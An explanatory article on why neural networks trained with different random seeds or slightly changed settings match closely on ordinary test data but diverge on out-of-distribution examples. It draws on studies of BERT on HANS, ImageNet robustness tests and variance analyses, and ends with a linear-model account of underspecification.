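# Why small training changes can move a neural network's accuracy on distant test examples more than on close ones

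## What counts as a small change and a distant example

Neural networks trained on the same data in nearly the same way can score almost identically on ordinary test examples but very differently on examples unlike the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of one layer. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, while accuracy on sentence pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

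Developers usually choose between networks by their ordinary score, so they may not notice a difference of this kind until the network is in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found such differences in models for photographs, retinal scans and text. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that have the same ordinary score but behave differently elsewhere. But researchers use "small" and "distant" loosely. A small change may mean one altered weight or an eightfold change in a setting, and a distant example may be a blurred photograph or a kind of object that never appeared in training.

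### How a network learns and how researchers test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes a picture's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The weights start out random, so its first answers are useless. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the training program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the answers are wrong. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

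In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a weight *w* with gradient *g* becomes

*w* − η(*g* + λ*w*).

The learning rate η sets how far each step goes. The weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it away from zero. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. SGD and AdamW are both common optimizers; AdamW scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set.

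Before training starts, experimenters randomly set aside some labelled examples for testing. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The share of test pictures that a network labels correctly is called its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because those pictures come from the same source as the training data. A network with high ID accuracy should also do well on new pictures from that source, but it may not do well on pictures from other sources. Its accuracy on those is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

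Many networks are fine-tuned, meaning that training starts from an already trained network, rather than from random weights, and continues on a narrower task. For example, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of unlabelled text. They added a randomly initialized classifier on top and trained the whole network for three epochs on labelled sentence pairs.

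### Settings and seeds

Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and number of epochs. The random seed is a number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines the chance elements of a run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, defines a training configuration as everything needed for training except the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed are therefore repetitions of the same experiment, while changing the learning rate makes it a different experiment even if the seed stays the same.

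What a seed controls depends on the experiment. When a network is trained from scratch, the seed sets every random starting weight and often the random crops and flips applied to training images. In the BERT experiment, all 100 runs started from the same pre-trained weights, so the seed controlled only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Changing the random seed is the smallest change that leaves the training recipe alone. It alters no decision that an experimenter would report or defend, and nobody has a reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, chose the seed for their tests for this reason and because changing it has no practical effect on ordinary validation scores.

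A new seed is a large change in terms of how many numbers it alters, though, since it can replace every starting weight at once. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller changes in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Early in training, disturbing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different basins, meaning that the training loss rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same disturbance later in training had no such effect, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. Jordan replicated an earlier result by Summers and Dinneen, in which changing one bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement between two networks' predictions as changing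 the seed, although he found that this depends on how long training lasts. A new seed is therefore the smallest change to the training recipe, but a far smaller disturbance to the weights can have effects of the same order in a network trained from scratch.

It is useful to give the size of a change to a setting as a factor, because doubling a setting is the same proportional change whatever its starting value. The learning rate, for example, multiplies the gradient, and its workable values span several orders of magnitude. Jordan tried every power of two from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2², a range of about four thousand to one. Adding 0.01 to a learning rate of 1.0 raises it by only 1%, while adding the same amount to a learning rate of 0.001 makes it eleven times as large.

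Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image classifiers over grids of settings that show why every report should give the factor by which a setting changed. With SGD, the learning rates for ResNets, a common family of image networks, were 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, a factor of 2 per step and 8 overall. For VGG networks, an older and simpler design, the factor was 3 per step and 27 overall. With AdamW, the ResNet learning rates ranged over a factor of 64. A summary would call all of these "different hyperparameters", but few engineers would call a 64-fold change small. Some changes can't be expressed as a factor, such as a switch from SGD to AdamW or a change from zero weight decay, which several of the AdamW grids include, to a positive value. Even the same learning rate, such as 0.1, has a different effect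 under the two optimizers, because AdamW rescales the steps.

### Three kinds of distance

The mildest distant examples belong to the same classes as the training data but use different kinds of pictures. ImageNet is a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C is a copy of its validation set with artificial damage, such as pixelation, motion blur or simulated snow, at graded strengths. A blurred photograph of a heron still shows a heron, so the original labels still apply and researchers can test the network without training it further. Researchers also use new photographs. ObjectNet shows familiar classes of object in unusual positions and settings, and D'Amour and colleagues tested a classifier of eye disease on retinal images from a type of camera that was absent from its training data.

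A second kind of distant example keeps the task but breaks a shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution because some cue usually goes with the right answer. These examples are distant because the relation between cue and answer has changed. The BERT runs use examples of this kind. Their training task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A network can do well on the training collection, MNLI, by assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words. The test set HANS contains pairs for which that assumption gives the right answer and pairs for which it does not. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" shares every word with "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not entail it. People find these sentences easy, and a heavily pixelated photograph looks further from its training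 data than they do from theirs, but a network that relies on word overlap will always get the pairs wrong where the assumption fails.

The third kind uses classes that were absent from training. The network cannot classify these directly, because a classifier with ten outputs has no output for an eleventh class. Chou and colleagues therefore use a linear probe. They freeze the trained network's weights and remove its final classifying layer, so that the network outputs a list of numbers for each picture, called its features. They then train a new linear classifier on the features of labelled pictures from the new classes, and measure its accuracy on other pictures of those classes. A linear classifier computes only a weighted sum of the features for each class, so it can use distinctions that are already clear in the features but can do little to create new ones. For example, it cannot distinguish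 two kinds of flower if the frozen network gives them the same features.

In the controlled experiments, the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the probes used either CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, or ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same 32 by 32 pixels. Some classes missing from CIFAR-10 still resemble classes in it. CIFAR-100 includes buses, which resemble the trucks in CIFAR-10, as well as flowers and trees, which resemble nothing in it. An average over all 100 classes therefore mixes nearer and farther cases.

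Accuracies on the three kinds of test cannot be compared directly, because chance accuracy depends on the number of classes. Random guessing yields 10% with ten equally common classes, 1% with a hundred and 0.1% with a thousand, so a probe with 40% accuracy is far above chance on CIFAR-100 but below chance on a two-way question. The labels can also differ between training and testing. MNLI has three answers and HANS has two, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment" when they scored HANS. They give chance on HANS as 50%. But on the swapped sentences, where "non-entailment" is always correct, a network that picked among its three original answers at random would score about 67%, and one that always followed the word-overlap rule would score zero. The best of the 100 BERT runs scored 66.2% on these sentences, no better than random guessing among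 the three answers.

The tests also measure different things. Tests on damaged photographs and on HANS score the network's own answers. A probe scores the network's features together with a new classifier, which has been trained on labelled examples of the classes in the test. A network could have features good enough for a high probe score and still give poor answers on snow-covered photographs. For these reasons, a ten-point fall on one kind of test and a five-point fall on another do not show that the first kind is twice as hard.

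### Sensitivity

Comparisons between runs on the same test are sounder. Sensitivity, as used here, is the change or spread in distant accuracy set beside the change or spread in ID accuracy *for the same runs*. D'Amour and colleagues judge their results in this way, with the spread on each distant test measured against the spread on the ordinary one. The following numbers are invented. Five networks share one configuration and differ only in seed:

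| Run (invented) | ID accuracy | Distant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.3% | 55% |
| B | 93.9% | 66% |
| C | 94.1% | 61% |
| D | 94.2% | 70% |
| E | 94.0% | 58% |

ID accuracy varies by 0.4 percentage points across the five runs, and distant accuracy varies by 15. The standard deviations, which describe the typical departure from the average, are about 0.16 and 6.0 points. It is better to give both figures than only their ratio, because the ratio becomes enormous when the ID spread is close to zero. A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the remaining errors when accuracy is high. At 94% it removes a sixth of them, and at 55% only one in 45. Run A has the highest ID accuracy of the five and the lowest distant accuracy, so anyone who chose the run with the best ID score would have got the worst one on distant examples. If the two accuracies had risen and fallen together, the spread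 would be just as wide, but ID accuracy would have indicated which runs did worse on distant examples.

Some of any spread is an accident of which examples ended up in the test set. Suppose that over many runs a fraction εᵢ of the networks gets example *i* wrong, and that errors on different examples are independent of each other. Accuracy on a test set of *n* examples will then vary between runs with variance

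(1/*n*²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

even if every network is equally good on the source as a whole. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each and found a standard deviation of 0.149 points on the test set, where this formula predicts 0.145. He estimated the real variation, on unlimited data from the same source, at 0.033 points. Most of the ordinary spread was noise, which means that a plain comparison of spreads can understate sensitivity. A small distant test set pushes the other way. With 1,000 distant examples and an average accuracy of 62%, the formula allows a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 points from this source, so it could not account for the 6.0 in the invented table. With 50 examples it could.

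Sensitivity to a change of setting is described by the shifts in average distant accuracy and average ID accuracy, together with the factor. Suppose, in the same invented case, that doubling the learning rate and training five more networks moves the ID average from 94.1% to 94.3% and the distant average from 62% to 54%. The eight-point fall is less decisive than it looks next to the 0.2-point gain if changing the seed alone gives distant accuracy a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of nearly 4 points, about half the size of the fall. Comparing just one run at each learning rate would have shown almost nothing about the learning rate's effect.

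## How far accuracy spreads when only the random seed changes

The 100 BERT runs differed only in their random seed, and their accuracy varied more on some kinds of sentence than on others. On MNLI, the ordinary test, the runs were nearly interchangeable. One MNLI item pairs "You outwitted me" with "You have never outwitted me", and the right answer is "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues tested every run on 9,815 sentence pairs. All 100 runs labelled 6,526 of them correctly and another 526 incorrectly, so the choice of run made no difference to the score on 72% of the pairs. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

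HANS has 30 types of sentence pair, and each type targets one of three shortcuts. The shortcuts are to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words, any unbroken string of words within it, or any complete clause or phrase inside it. The shortcut gives the right answer in 15 of the types, and the runs averaged 96% or more on 14 of those. It gives the wrong answer in the other 15, where the runs differed greatly on some types and hardly at all on others. In each of the following examples, the second sentence does not follow from the first.

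| Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
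| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. / The senator saw the actor. | 0% | 23% | 7% | 4 points |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The word-overlap shortcut fails on the passive sentences in the last row, as it does on the swapped sentences in the first row, but no run learned to handle the passive ones. When every run fails a test, accuracy varies little between runs, however far the test is from the training data.

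McCoy and colleagues cite a similar result from 2018, when Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks on an artificial symbol-replacement task. The networks consistently scored above 99% on the ordinary test but ranged from close to 0% to over 90% on the most variable distant test. Such earlier experiments used simple, synthetic tasks whose training sets deliberately left out certain examples. MNLI is a large collection of natural sentences that nobody designed to be ambiguous, yet networks trained on it with different seeds still generalized differently. McCoy and colleagues suspected that training could reach many equally good solutions and that the seed determined which one it reached.

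### Underspecification and structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues described this situation formally in 2020. Suppose that a training procedure picks a network *f* from some class of networks by making its risk small, where the risk is the average loss on examples *X* with labels *Y* from the training source *P*:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *P*.

Let F* be the set of networks that the training procedure could return with close to the lowest possible risk. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many networks, but this is a problem only when those networks behave differently on examples from a different distribution.

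An older explanation for poor results on distant data is that the wrong rule scores best on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a network would need to use the ink to get a top score on the ordinary test, and a new seed should not help. In an underspecified problem, a network without the defect would score just as well, and a new seed may produce one.

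Repeated training can therefore help show whether the training data forced a network to fail, but only one of the possible results is conclusive. If equally accurate runs differ widely on a distant test, the training data did not force the worst of them to fail. If all the runs fail in the same way, as BERT did on the passive sentences, the data may have forced the failure, or the training method may arrive at the same kind of solution every time. D'Amour and colleagues call their sets of retrained networks a conservative indicator, since a few dozen runs sample only part of F*.

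Their main experiment with photographs used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained on ImageNet with a different seed. They tested these on ImageNet-C at the highest level of damage and on ObjectNet. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger photograph collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The BiT copies differed in their fine-tuning seed and in the method for setting the new starting weights, so their spread does not come purely from the seed. The table below gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

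| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9% (0.11 points) | 86.2% (0.09 points) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread was about 22 times the ordinary spread on pixelated photographs but only about three times on photographs with changed brightness. The larger network was far more accurate on every damaged set, but it varied more than ResNet-50 on low-contrast pictures. Part of the reason may be that ResNet-50 averaged only 9% on those pictures, which left little room for lower scores. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which runs did well on the damaged pictures. For both networks, the confidence interval for every such correlation included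 zero. With 50 and 30 runs, that rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system. They trained ten networks, differing only in the seed for fine-tuning, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs taken in the United States and India. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and a fifth type served as the distant test. AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one, varied more between runs on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. A wider spread was likely in any case because the fifth camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary set. But the difference was still larger than chance would easily produce in a statistical test that allowed for the two sizes (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also compared the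 probabilities that two of the networks assigned with how often patients really had the disease. On this comparison, the two networks were nearly identical on the four familiar cameras and clearly different on the fifth. Ten runs and 287 images are modest evidence, but a hospital with the new camera could not have found this defect with the original test set.

### How much spread chance allows

The formula in the previous section assumes that errors on different examples are independent, which is often false for distant examples. A run that gets one swapped sentence wrong will probably get the next one wrong too.

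To see what this does, let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run classifies example *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. Suppose for simplicity that every example has the same probability *p* of being right across runs, and that any two examples have the same correlation *r*. Then each *Cᵢ* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance *r p*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is the average of the *n* values, so its variance is 1/*n*² times the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

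Var(accuracy) = (1/*n*²) [*n p*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1) *r p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

With 1,000 examples and *p* = 0.5, the standard deviation of accuracy is 1.6 points if the correlation *r* is 0, 5.2 points if it is 0.01, and 15.9 points if it is 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 is too weak to notice in any single pair of examples, but a test with 1,000 examples contains almost half a million pairs. Accuracy on 1,000 examples with that correlation varies about as much as accuracy on ten independent examples.

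Adding test examples shrinks only the independent part of the variance. As *n* grows, the variance approaches *r p*(1 − *p*), so with 100,000 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.16 points at *r* = 0 but is still 15.8 points at *r* = 0.1.

The formula also gives the correlation between examples from the observed spread. The BERT runs averaged 19% on swapped sentences with a standard deviation of 17 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.19. Independent errors on a thousand such sentences would have given a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. For ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, independent errors on 50,000 pictures would give at most 0.18 points, and the observed 2.4 points imply a correlation just under 0.004. Both spreads are much too wide to be an accident of which examples the test contains. A barely measurable tendency for the model to get pictures right or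 wrong together is enough to explain the ResNet-50 spread, but the BERT spread requires a strong tendency.

Because the spread on ObjectNet was small, D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread that would result if the errors had fallen at random among the 50 networks. Random errors could easily account for the variation on ImageNet (p = 0.203) but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

### Where the correlation comes from

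Zhou, Nie and colleagues measured the two parts of the variance directly in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020). They trained several language models ten times each with different seeds and tested them on MNLI, HANS and a dozen other collections of sentence pairs. For each collection, they separately added up the variances of individual examples and the covariances of all pairs of examples. The next table gives the square roots for BERT, in percentage points. The stress test and EQUATE both contain problems about numbers or quantities.

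| Test | Total | Independent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| EQUATE, natural sentences | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, synthetic sentences | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

Single predictions were no less stable on HANS than on MNLI. Almost all of the extra spread came from examples that changed together.

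Zhou and colleagues trace this to the way people build such tests. HANS consists of templates filled with a small stock of words such as "lawyer", "senator" and "manager". When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples in their original order, sentences from the same template formed visible blocks. The pair of examples with the highest covariance had different right answers but shared much of their vocabulary. One began "Though the author encouraged the lawyer" and the other began "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager". The two halves of EQUATE also fit this explanation. They address similar problems, but the synthetic half's shared part was eleven times as large as the natural half's.

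The spread for HANS as a whole is 1.51 points, much smaller than the 17 points for swapped sentences, because the overall score averages over different kinds of sentence. Zhou and colleagues reported one score for all of HANS, half of which consists of sentences that nearly every run gets right. McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12 points on the sentences that break the word-overlap shortcut. These make up one sixth of HANS, so they would add only about two points to the overall spread. A single score for a mixed test can therefore look fairly steady even when accuracy on one kind of sentence varies widely between runs.

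Another figure from Zhou and colleagues overstates the spread. They report that results on some collections were up to 27 times as unstable as on MNLI, after adjusting for the size of each collection. The adjustment multiplies each standard deviation by the square root of the number of examples, which, as they acknowledge, is correct only if errors are independent. For BERT on HANS, it raises the ratio from about 6 to about 11. The errors on HANS are far from independent, so the unadjusted ratio is the better figure.

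They also tracked the scores during training. MNLI accuracy rose smoothly, but accuracy on HANS and on the numerical stress test kept jumping, sometimes by a large amount between consecutive saved copies of the network. Some of the difference between finished runs may therefore depend on when training happened to stop.

Zhou and colleagues recommend more varied tests, but they also attribute the instability to the models, which have not learned the relevant grammar firmly enough to apply it every time. With a correlation of 0.19, even a very large set of swapped sentences provides only about as much information as five independent questions. The score is therefore a very good measure of whether a network can tell subject from object, but a poor measure of its grasp of grammar in general. A more varied test would lower the spread because swapped sentences would make up less of it, but the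 runs that failed on those sentences would still fail whenever a user typed one.

### Test-set noise and real differences between runs

Jordan supplies the mathematics that connects correlated errors with real differences. He distinguishes a network's accuracy on a particular test set from its accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test set came, meaning an unlimited supply of similar examples. He proves that the variance of the second quantity between runs equals the average covariance between two examples drawn at random from the distribution. Correlated errors are thus what a real difference between runs looks like on a test. To estimate the distribution-wise variance, he takes the variance on the test set, subtracts the part that independent errors would produce, and rescales slightly:

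σ² = [*n*/(*n* − 1)] × [Var(test-set error) − (1/*n*²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)],

where εᵢ is again the fraction of runs that get example *i* wrong. He obtained the figure of 0.033 points for CIFAR-10 in the previous section in this way.

Accuracy varied much more between runs for BERT-large than for the smaller BERT-base when each was fine-tuned 1,000 times on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. On the 1,725-example test set, BERT-base's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but on the underlying distribution it was only 0.21 points, so about 7% of the test-set variance came from real differences between runs. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so about 86% of the variance was real. Some BERT-large runs differed by more than 15 points. These were ordinary test examples, so a wide spread doesn't by itself show that a test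 is distant, because the fine-tuning may just be unstable.

The noise on an ordinary test set follows from a regularity in how runs disagree. If 30% of the runs call a certain group of pictures cats, then about 30% of those pictures really are cats. Jordan proves that when this holds exactly and there are two classes, the expected variance on a test set of *n* examples is

error rate/(2*n*) + (1 − 1/*n*) × distribution-wise variance.

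When the second term is negligible, one can estimate the spread in accuracy without repeating the training. For example, a 10% error rate on 1,000 test examples gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Jordan built 511 two-way tasks from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the first term alone accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between them.

The second term is no longer negligible on distant photographs. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated the distribution-wise standard deviation on five test sets:

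| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renderings of familiar classes | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings of familiar classes | 0.257 points |

With test-set noise removed, the variation among networks that differed only in their seed was between seven and eight times as large on sketches as on ordinary photographs. This is firmer evidence than a comparison of raw spreads. The absolute differences are small, though. Jordan calculates that 50 runs will usually include two that differ by more than one point on sketches, far less than the 66-point range of the BERT runs. The runs that did well on sketches tended to do slightly better on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like pictures, but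 their results on ObjectNet were unrelated. So the runs do not seem to divide into generally robust and generally fragile ones, and a good result on one distant test does little to predict the result on another.

Jordan's conclusion that differences between seeds are mostly harmless applies to the average accuracy of ordinary image classifiers, trained for long enough, on new examples from the training source. There, a run with a lucky test score is no better than the others on fresh data. After only 4 epochs of CIFAR-10 training, the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.52 points, about 16 times as large as after 64 epochs. Jordan names unstable fine-tuning and shifted test data as exceptions, and says the reason for the second is unknown. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained for 128 epochs with different seeds still gave different answers on about 5% of the test pictures, so equally accurate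 networks may disagree about a particular picture.

### Fine-tuned language models

McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating BERT's pre-training for each run would make the results even more variable. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times, fine-tuned each copy 20 times, and measured how much the resulting networks relied on gender stereotypes. In one task, the network scores how similar two sentences are. If it rates "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", it links the profession with men. They computed this preference for many professions and correlated it with the real share of women in each. Across the 100 networks, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although scores on the ordinary similarity test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, where the network decides whom a pronoun refers to, correlations ranged from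 0.26 to 0.51, while ordinary accuracies stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The size of the preference depended on the pre-training run as well as on the fine-tuning seed. The experiment measured reliance on a shortcut rather than accuracy, but it also shows that networks with similar scores on the ordinary test can differ widely on another measure.

Comparisons across several seeds are rare for newer models because these are much larger and cost more to retrain, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds per model. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) used ten in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, where they fine-tuned two models on twelve standard language tasks. They trained all of the roughly 350 million weights in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. For Llama3.2-3B, which has about 3.2 billion weights, they used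 LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here about 2.3 million.

RoBERTa's standard deviation (which their table labels "variance") ranged from 0.06 points on a task with a large training set to almost 17 points on two tasks with small ones. One of those two, the entailment test RTE, appears in both collections they used. RoBERTa averaged 85.0% on it in one collection, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 72.9% in the other, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. The most likely explanation is that some runs in the second group failed to learn at all. For example, six runs at 86% and four at 53%, which is close to chance on a two-way question, would give an average of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points. An ordinary test exposes failed runs like these at once, unlike the spread among the BERT runs on HANS.

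Llama's accuracy varied less than RoBERTa's on most tasks, but on the first version of RTE its standard deviation was 3.3 points, more than twice RoBERTa's. Bui and colleagues think LoRA is probably the reason for the general improvement, since it leaves so few weights free to vary. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the two models also differ in size, design and pre-training. Runs with similar accuracy could still give different answers. On MultiRC, a reading test, Llama's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points around an average of 80%, yet two runs gave the same answer to just 87% of the questions on average. Bui and colleagues used only ordinary test data, so their results don't show how much the accuracy of such models would vary on distant examples. The widest spreads on distant examples described here come from BERT.

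Two experiments suggest that the seed still matters when developers compare training methods for language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes LoRA fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed. The model always chose its most probable next word, so chance played no part in the answers. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three runs of the last stage of training, all from the same starting point. The original run scored 69.2% on general-knowledge questions held out from training, and the two repetitions scored 67.7% and 67.2%.

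## Why training data fix nearby predictions and leave distant ones open

Training changes a network only in ways that affect its answers on the training examples. The network's other properties depend on the random seed or the settings, and they may still affect its answers on other examples.

### Two cues that always agree

Suppose that a model sorts objects into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, using two cues, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its output is

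*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

and its answer is the sign of that output. The first cue really determines the class, but the two cues agree in every training example. The only training inputs are therefore (1, 1), labelled +1, and (−1, −1), labelled −1. The model fits both exactly whenever

*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

The weights (1, 0) use only the real cue and the weights (0, 1) use only the other cue, yet both fit the training data perfectly. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

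The choice depends on how training proceeds. The squared loss on either example is ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², and its gradient is *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1 for both weights. Let both weights start at zero, with a learning rate of *a* for the first and *b* for the second. Each step then changes them by

Δ*w*₁ = *a*(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂) and Δ*w*₂ = *b*(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂).

The bracket is the same in both, so *w*₂ is always *b*/*a* times *w*₁. If the steps are small enough for training to converge, it ends when the weights add up to 1, at

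*w*₁ = *a*/(*a* + *b*) and *w*₂ = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The table shows what happens when *b*/*a* rises from 0.9 to 1.1, a factor of 1.22.

| Input | Output at *b*/*a* = 0.9 | Output at *b*/*a* = 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.953 | 0.948 | −0.005 |
| (1, −1) | 0.053 | −0.048 | −0.100 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The output doesn't change on the training input and barely changes on a slightly different one, but it changes sign where the cues conflict. The correct output for the conflicting input (1, −1) is +1, because the first cue is the real one, so accuracy on conflicting examples falls from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on ordinary examples stays at 100%.

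Ordinary differences in scale between cues can act like unequal learning rates. Multiplying the second cue by *c* before training has the same effect as multiplying *b* by *c*², so changing the scale of one cue by 11% would have as much effect as the change in the table.

The random seed can have the same effect. If the two learning rates are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ stays constant. That difference is the output at (1, −1), so the trained model gives the same output there as it did with its random starting weights. If both starting weights come from the same distribution, about half of all runs will score 100% on conflicting examples and the other half 0%. Weight decay doesn't change these scores, because it multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ at each step, which shrinks the output without changing its sign.

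### Directions that the data do not cover

The same reasoning applies to a linear model with any number of inputs. If the rows of a matrix *X* are the training inputs and *y* lists their labels, a model with weights *w* fits the data perfectly if *Xw* = *y*. If *Xv* = 0, then the weights *w* + *v* fit just as well, since *X*(*w* + *v*) = *Xw*. The set of all such *v* is the null space of *X*. In the two-cue model, it consists of the multiples of (1, −1). D'Amour and colleagues use a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations as their basic analogy for underspecification.

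Gradient descent with a single learning rate cannot move the weights within the null space. The gradient of the squared loss, *X*ᵀ(*Xw* − *y*), is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and every training input is orthogonal to every *v* in the null space. Without weight decay, training therefore leaves the null-space component of the starting weights unchanged.

Now take two models that fit the data equally well and differ by *v*. On a new input *x* their outputs differ by *v*·*x*. Split *x* into a combination of training inputs and a remainder *r* at right angles to all of them. The combination contributes nothing, so

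*v*·*x* = *v*·*r*, which is at most |*v*| |*r*|.

For the input (1, 0.9) the remainder is (0.05, −0.05). For (1, −1) the remainder is the whole input, which is 20 times as long, so the output moved 20 times as far. For (10, 10) the remainder is zero, so the training data fix the output there, even though the nearest training example is almost 13 units away. They leave the output at (1, −1) open, although that input is only 2 units from a training example. Distance matters only to the extent that it takes an input in a direction the training data do not cover. HANS sentences are distant in this sense, although they look much like the training sentences.

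Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, but the variation in some directions may be too small for the network to learn from before training ends. If the inputs have variance *s*² along one of their principal directions, each training step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − η*s*², where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with variance 1 loses nearly all of its error within 100 steps, while a direction with variance 0.0001 still has 90% of its error after 10,000 steps. The number of epochs and the learning rate therefore affect how many of these low-variance directions the network learns.

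D'Amour and colleagues found a real case of near-identical cues in medical genetics, where they used linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so highly correlated that researchers commonly sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. The team built 1,000 predictors that used different variants from the same clusters. The predictors did about equally well on mainly British test subjects, like those in the training data. Their errors varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the predictors' performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the mainly British group and no better on the other.

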